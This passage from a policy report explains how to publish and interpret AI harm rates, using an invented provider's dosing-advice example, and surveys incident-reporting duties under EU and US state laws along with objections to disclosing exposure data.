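| **All, at the 2025 case mix** | January–June 2026 | – | – | 118 | 109–127 |

| What to publish | The invented provider's entry |
|---|---|
| Event definition and version | Version 2, applied to both periods: a reply that recommends more than the label's maximum dose, whether or not anyone takes it |
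| Denominator and source | Conversations in which a user asks how much of a medicine to take, from server logs. In a random sample from each period, 94% really were about doses |
| Detection method | Detector 4 flags replies and a pharmacist confirms them. It found 400 of 500 planted cases in the 2025 logs and 405 of 500 in the 2026 logs |
| Changes to detection | Detector 4 replaced detector 3 on 1 January 2026 |
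| Old and new series | Detector 3: 112 per million, then 80. Detector 4: 140, then 99 |
| Dates | Harms dated by the reply. Data cut-off: 30 September 2026 |
| Completeness | Pharmacists have checked every flag from 2025 and 98% of those from 2026 |
| Shared causes | Two faults caused three harms each, and the rest appear unrelated |

The provider could truthfully announce that its harm rate fell by 29%, from 140 to 99 per million. Readers can see from the release that about half of this fall came from a smaller share of questions about children. With the case mix held fixed, the rate fell by 16%. It fell by a fifth in conversations about adults' doses, while the fall for children is small enough to be due to chance.

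The other entries rule out some simpler explanations. Detection barely changed between the two sets of logs, and the unchecked flags would raise the 2026 count only from 792 to about 808. Without the old and new series side by side, someone might have compared detector 3's 2025 figure with detector 4's 2026 figure and found a fall from 112 to 99, or 12%, which is less than half the fall measured with either detector alone.

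Counts are worth printing alongside the rates because readers can use them to merge groups, choose another reference mix or calculate a different interval. The provider should also keep old editions online, because isolating Waymo's crashes in the first half of 2026 required figures from two editions.

### How to read someone else's rate

Few publishers provide all of this, so a reader usually has to work with gaps. The checks are best done in this order:

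1. Compare the definition of harm in the two periods. If it changed, the figures measure different things, and there is no trend to interpret until the publisher recounts one of them. If the denominator is itself a count of incidents, the figure is a severity share, and better detection alone can lower it.
2. Look for growth in the denominator that gave nobody more opportunity to come to harm. If there was some, try another measure of use. Where two sensible denominators give opposite trends, the direction is unknown.
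3. Find out how the publisher detects harm and whether that changed. If the release doesn't explain this, work out how far detection would have had to drop to produce the whole fall, and judge whether anything could have caused such a drop.
4. Compare the data cut-off with the end of the latest period. If late reports are still arriving, leave that period out or compare it with an earlier one at the same age.
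5. Look for strata. Without them the rate may still describe the average use correctly, but it can't show whether the system became safer for any particular kind of user.
6. Read the counts and intervals. If the numbers are too small, the data are consistent with both an improvement and a deterioration.

The definition and denominator come first because no later calculation can fix a comparison between two different quantities. Detection and delay come before case mix because standardising miscounted rates carries the error into the total. Chance comes last because an uncertainty interval accounts only for chance, and a narrow interval around a biased figure is likely to make people trust the figure more than they should.

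A failed check usually means that nobody outside the company can tell whether the system became more dangerous, and rarely proves that it did. Mengesha and colleagues treat being unable to tell as a legitimate result, and abstain when experts cannot agree on a plausible range or when the range spans more than a factor of 100.

### What current laws collect

None of the main AI reporting laws would produce a release like the invented example. They require reports of individual incidents, mostly severe ones, but not of how much people used the system.

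| Law | When incident reporting applies | Exposure data or strata | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Formally since August 2026, in practice from December 2027 | Not required | Not required |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Not required | Anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Not among the required contents of a report | Anonymised annual report from 2028 |
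| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027 | None mentioned in law firms' summaries | Redacted audit reports from 2028 |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves this article in force from 2 August 2026 but postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys, so until they start the reporting duty applies to almost no systems.

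Older systems mostly stay exempt after those dates unless their designs change significantly. Reports will therefore rise for years as new systems replace exempt ones. If a tenth of the systems in use are covered in one year and half are covered two years later, reports will grow fivefold even if use, safety and honesty in reporting stay the same.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Commission issued a template for these reports in November 2025. The number of reports may differ from the number of incidents because companies may group similar incidents together, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

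The EU could still ask providers for exposure data. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lives, and the Commission must issue guidance on their monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. That guidance could recommend counting uses by type, but it will be weaker than the binding template the Act called for before the amendment removed it. National authorities must also send the Commission every serious-incident report they receive, so the Commission will hold the numerators for EU-wide harm rates. However, Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one has a mandate to combine or publish them.

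The American laws cover much rarer events. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines a catastrophic risk as one that involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of damage. The state laws also cover some security breaches, but they would not cover an ordinary overdose after bad advice.

Counsel Stack reproduces the four fields on California's incident form: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four for New York. Neither state asks how many people were using the model.

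Another reason California's annual report will be hard to turn into a rate is that it will cover incidents officials have *reviewed* since the previous report, whenever they happened. If 12 incidents occur in each of two years but officials review 6 in the first and 18 in the second, the published count will triple. The report will also be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders won't be able to match incidents to a particular company's use.

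New York's law leaves more room to improve the data. It creates an office that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* adds that the office can require follow-up reports after an incident. The office might use those reports to ask for exposure data, at least for the product involved.

In all four cases the deadline starts when a company learns of an incident. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the limit is 72 hours in both Illinois and New York. That shortens the delay between discovery and report, but not the months that may pass before anyone discovers the harm.

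### Common formats without a common measure of use

International work has concentrated on describing incidents in the same way, which would make incident collections easier to compare. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AIID with the AIAAIC collection and found only six fields in common: an identifier, a title, a description, the date, the developer and the deployer. Anyone comparing the two by country, sector or severity must first add the missing information.

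The OECD is developing a common reporting framework, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) aims to align the EU's incident monitoring with OECD work "wherever possible". Shared fields would improve the numerator by making it easier to remove duplicates and compare sources. But Santoro wrote in April 2026 that neither the OECD nor the EU had solved the denominator problem. Mengesha and colleagues found no agreed way to analyse incident data over time and no validated method for monitoring AI after deployment.

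American healthcare has the same gap, despite its long experience of counting adverse events. Santoro explains that federal rules on medical AI require developers to describe things like their training data and how they manage bias, but no major regulator has a method for turning counts of harm into rates. A proposed rule would also remove some of the requirements to provide these descriptions.

### Objections to publishing exposure

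Companies have several reasons to resist publishing a harm rate, and the burden of counting use is probably the weakest. Most providers already count use to bill customers or plan capacity, and the EU's monitoring duty will require many of them to analyse performance anyway. The US road regulator gave extra work as one reason for refusing to collect mileage, although Waymo publishes its own.

Finding harms takes more work than counting use. If the invented provider's pharmacists check 2,000 flagged replies and 1,000 sampled conversations at three minutes each, they spend 150 hours every half-year. A large company can easily pay for those hours. A start-up with two recorded harms would gain little from the work, because the interval around its harm rate would be too wide to be useful. It could publish its counts and let an industry body pool them with others.

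Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because exposure by type of use shows competitors where a product is growing. The usual compromise is to publish a coarse range. This can distinguish a product with 100 harms per million uses from one with 5,000, but it can hide a trend. Suppose the invented provider reports only 4 to 6 million conversations in the first period and 6 to 10 million in the second. Use might have stayed the same or grown by as much as 2.5-fold. Since harms rose by 13%, the rate could have fallen by as much as 55% or risen by as much as 13%.

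An index works better for trends. The provider sets its total use in 2025 to 100 and reports 160 for 2026. Outsiders can then divide the growth in harms (a factor of 1.13) by the growth in use (1.6) and get the same 29% fall in the harm rate, without learning the number of conversations. If the provider also splits the index by case type, into 80 and 20 for 2025 and 144 and 16 for 2026, they can correct for case mix. The provider would have to leave out the rates per million, because anyone could divide the harm counts by those rates to work out its total use.

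Users' privacy is most at risk in small groups. Hiding a small group's figures isn't enough if the total and the other groups' figures are public. In the example, subtracting 576 from 792 gives the number of harms in conversations about children. To prevent this, the provider would need to merge groups or hide the figures for at least two. Totals for large groups reveal little about any one person, but someone still has to read private conversations to produce them. Agarwal and Nene suggest that fear of privacy breaches may also discourage people from reporting incidents.

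Breaking harm rates down by traits such as ethnicity or health also raises a legal question. The EU's amended Act allows companies to process such sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the permission now extends beyond high-risk systems. But the permission does not require companies to look for bias, so they may still not measure the groups that Santoro most wants to see.

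### Legal risk and confidential reporting

The strongest objection to voluntary publication is the fear of lawsuits, which also discourages companies from recording failures. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability. People who expect a fine are less willing to volunteer what went wrong. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

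Aviation has taken this approach. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. Several channels also help show how complete the record is. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the agency's systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7%. No comparable estimate exists for AI incidents in general.

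California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which may make developers more candid but also prevents outsiders from checking the state's conclusions. A reasonable compromise would be to keep accounts of individual failures confidential and publish the counts, exposure and methods. Plaintiffs could still use a published rate against a company, so some companies will not publish one unless the law requires all of them to.

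Companies also have a financial reason to disclose their harm rates. Santoro reports that insurers including AIG and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI claims. A company with a credible harm rate would have a stronger case for cover than one that can show only that it followed its own procedures.

### Gaming the rate, and who could catch it

Once a harm rate affects sales or premiums, companies will be tempted to lower it without reducing harm. The easiest way is to add low-risk conversations to the denominator. If the invented provider also counted 2 million conversations that only mention a medicine, its 2026 rate would drop from 99 to 79 per million.

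Anyone who saw the sample result in the release would notice this padding. In the original data, 94% of sampled conversations really were about doses, but after the padding only 75% would be. An outsider should draw the sample, because the provider could misreport it.

Relabelling severity is harder to spot, because moving borderline cases between severity groups can lower the rate in each. Publishing the total across all severities helps, as does applying the newest labels to old incidents. Companies can also lower their reported rates by looking less hard for incidents. The best protection against this is for an outsider to plant the test cases.

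From 2028, Illinois will require auditors inside the largest AI developers to assess whether each developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls work, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Nothing in that description requires auditors to verify a harm rate, but an auditor who found that a company had replaced its detector without disclosing it could reasonably mention it.

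An outside evaluator with access to a company's usage logs could draw the random sample, plant the test cases and recalculate the rate without releasing any conversations or the company's exact volume of use. Several companies could also give one evaluator their figures and let it publish a pooled rate. Pooling needs at least three companies, because with only two, each can subtract its own figures to find the other's. Any such arrangement would have to let the evaluator publish the result even when the rate goes up.
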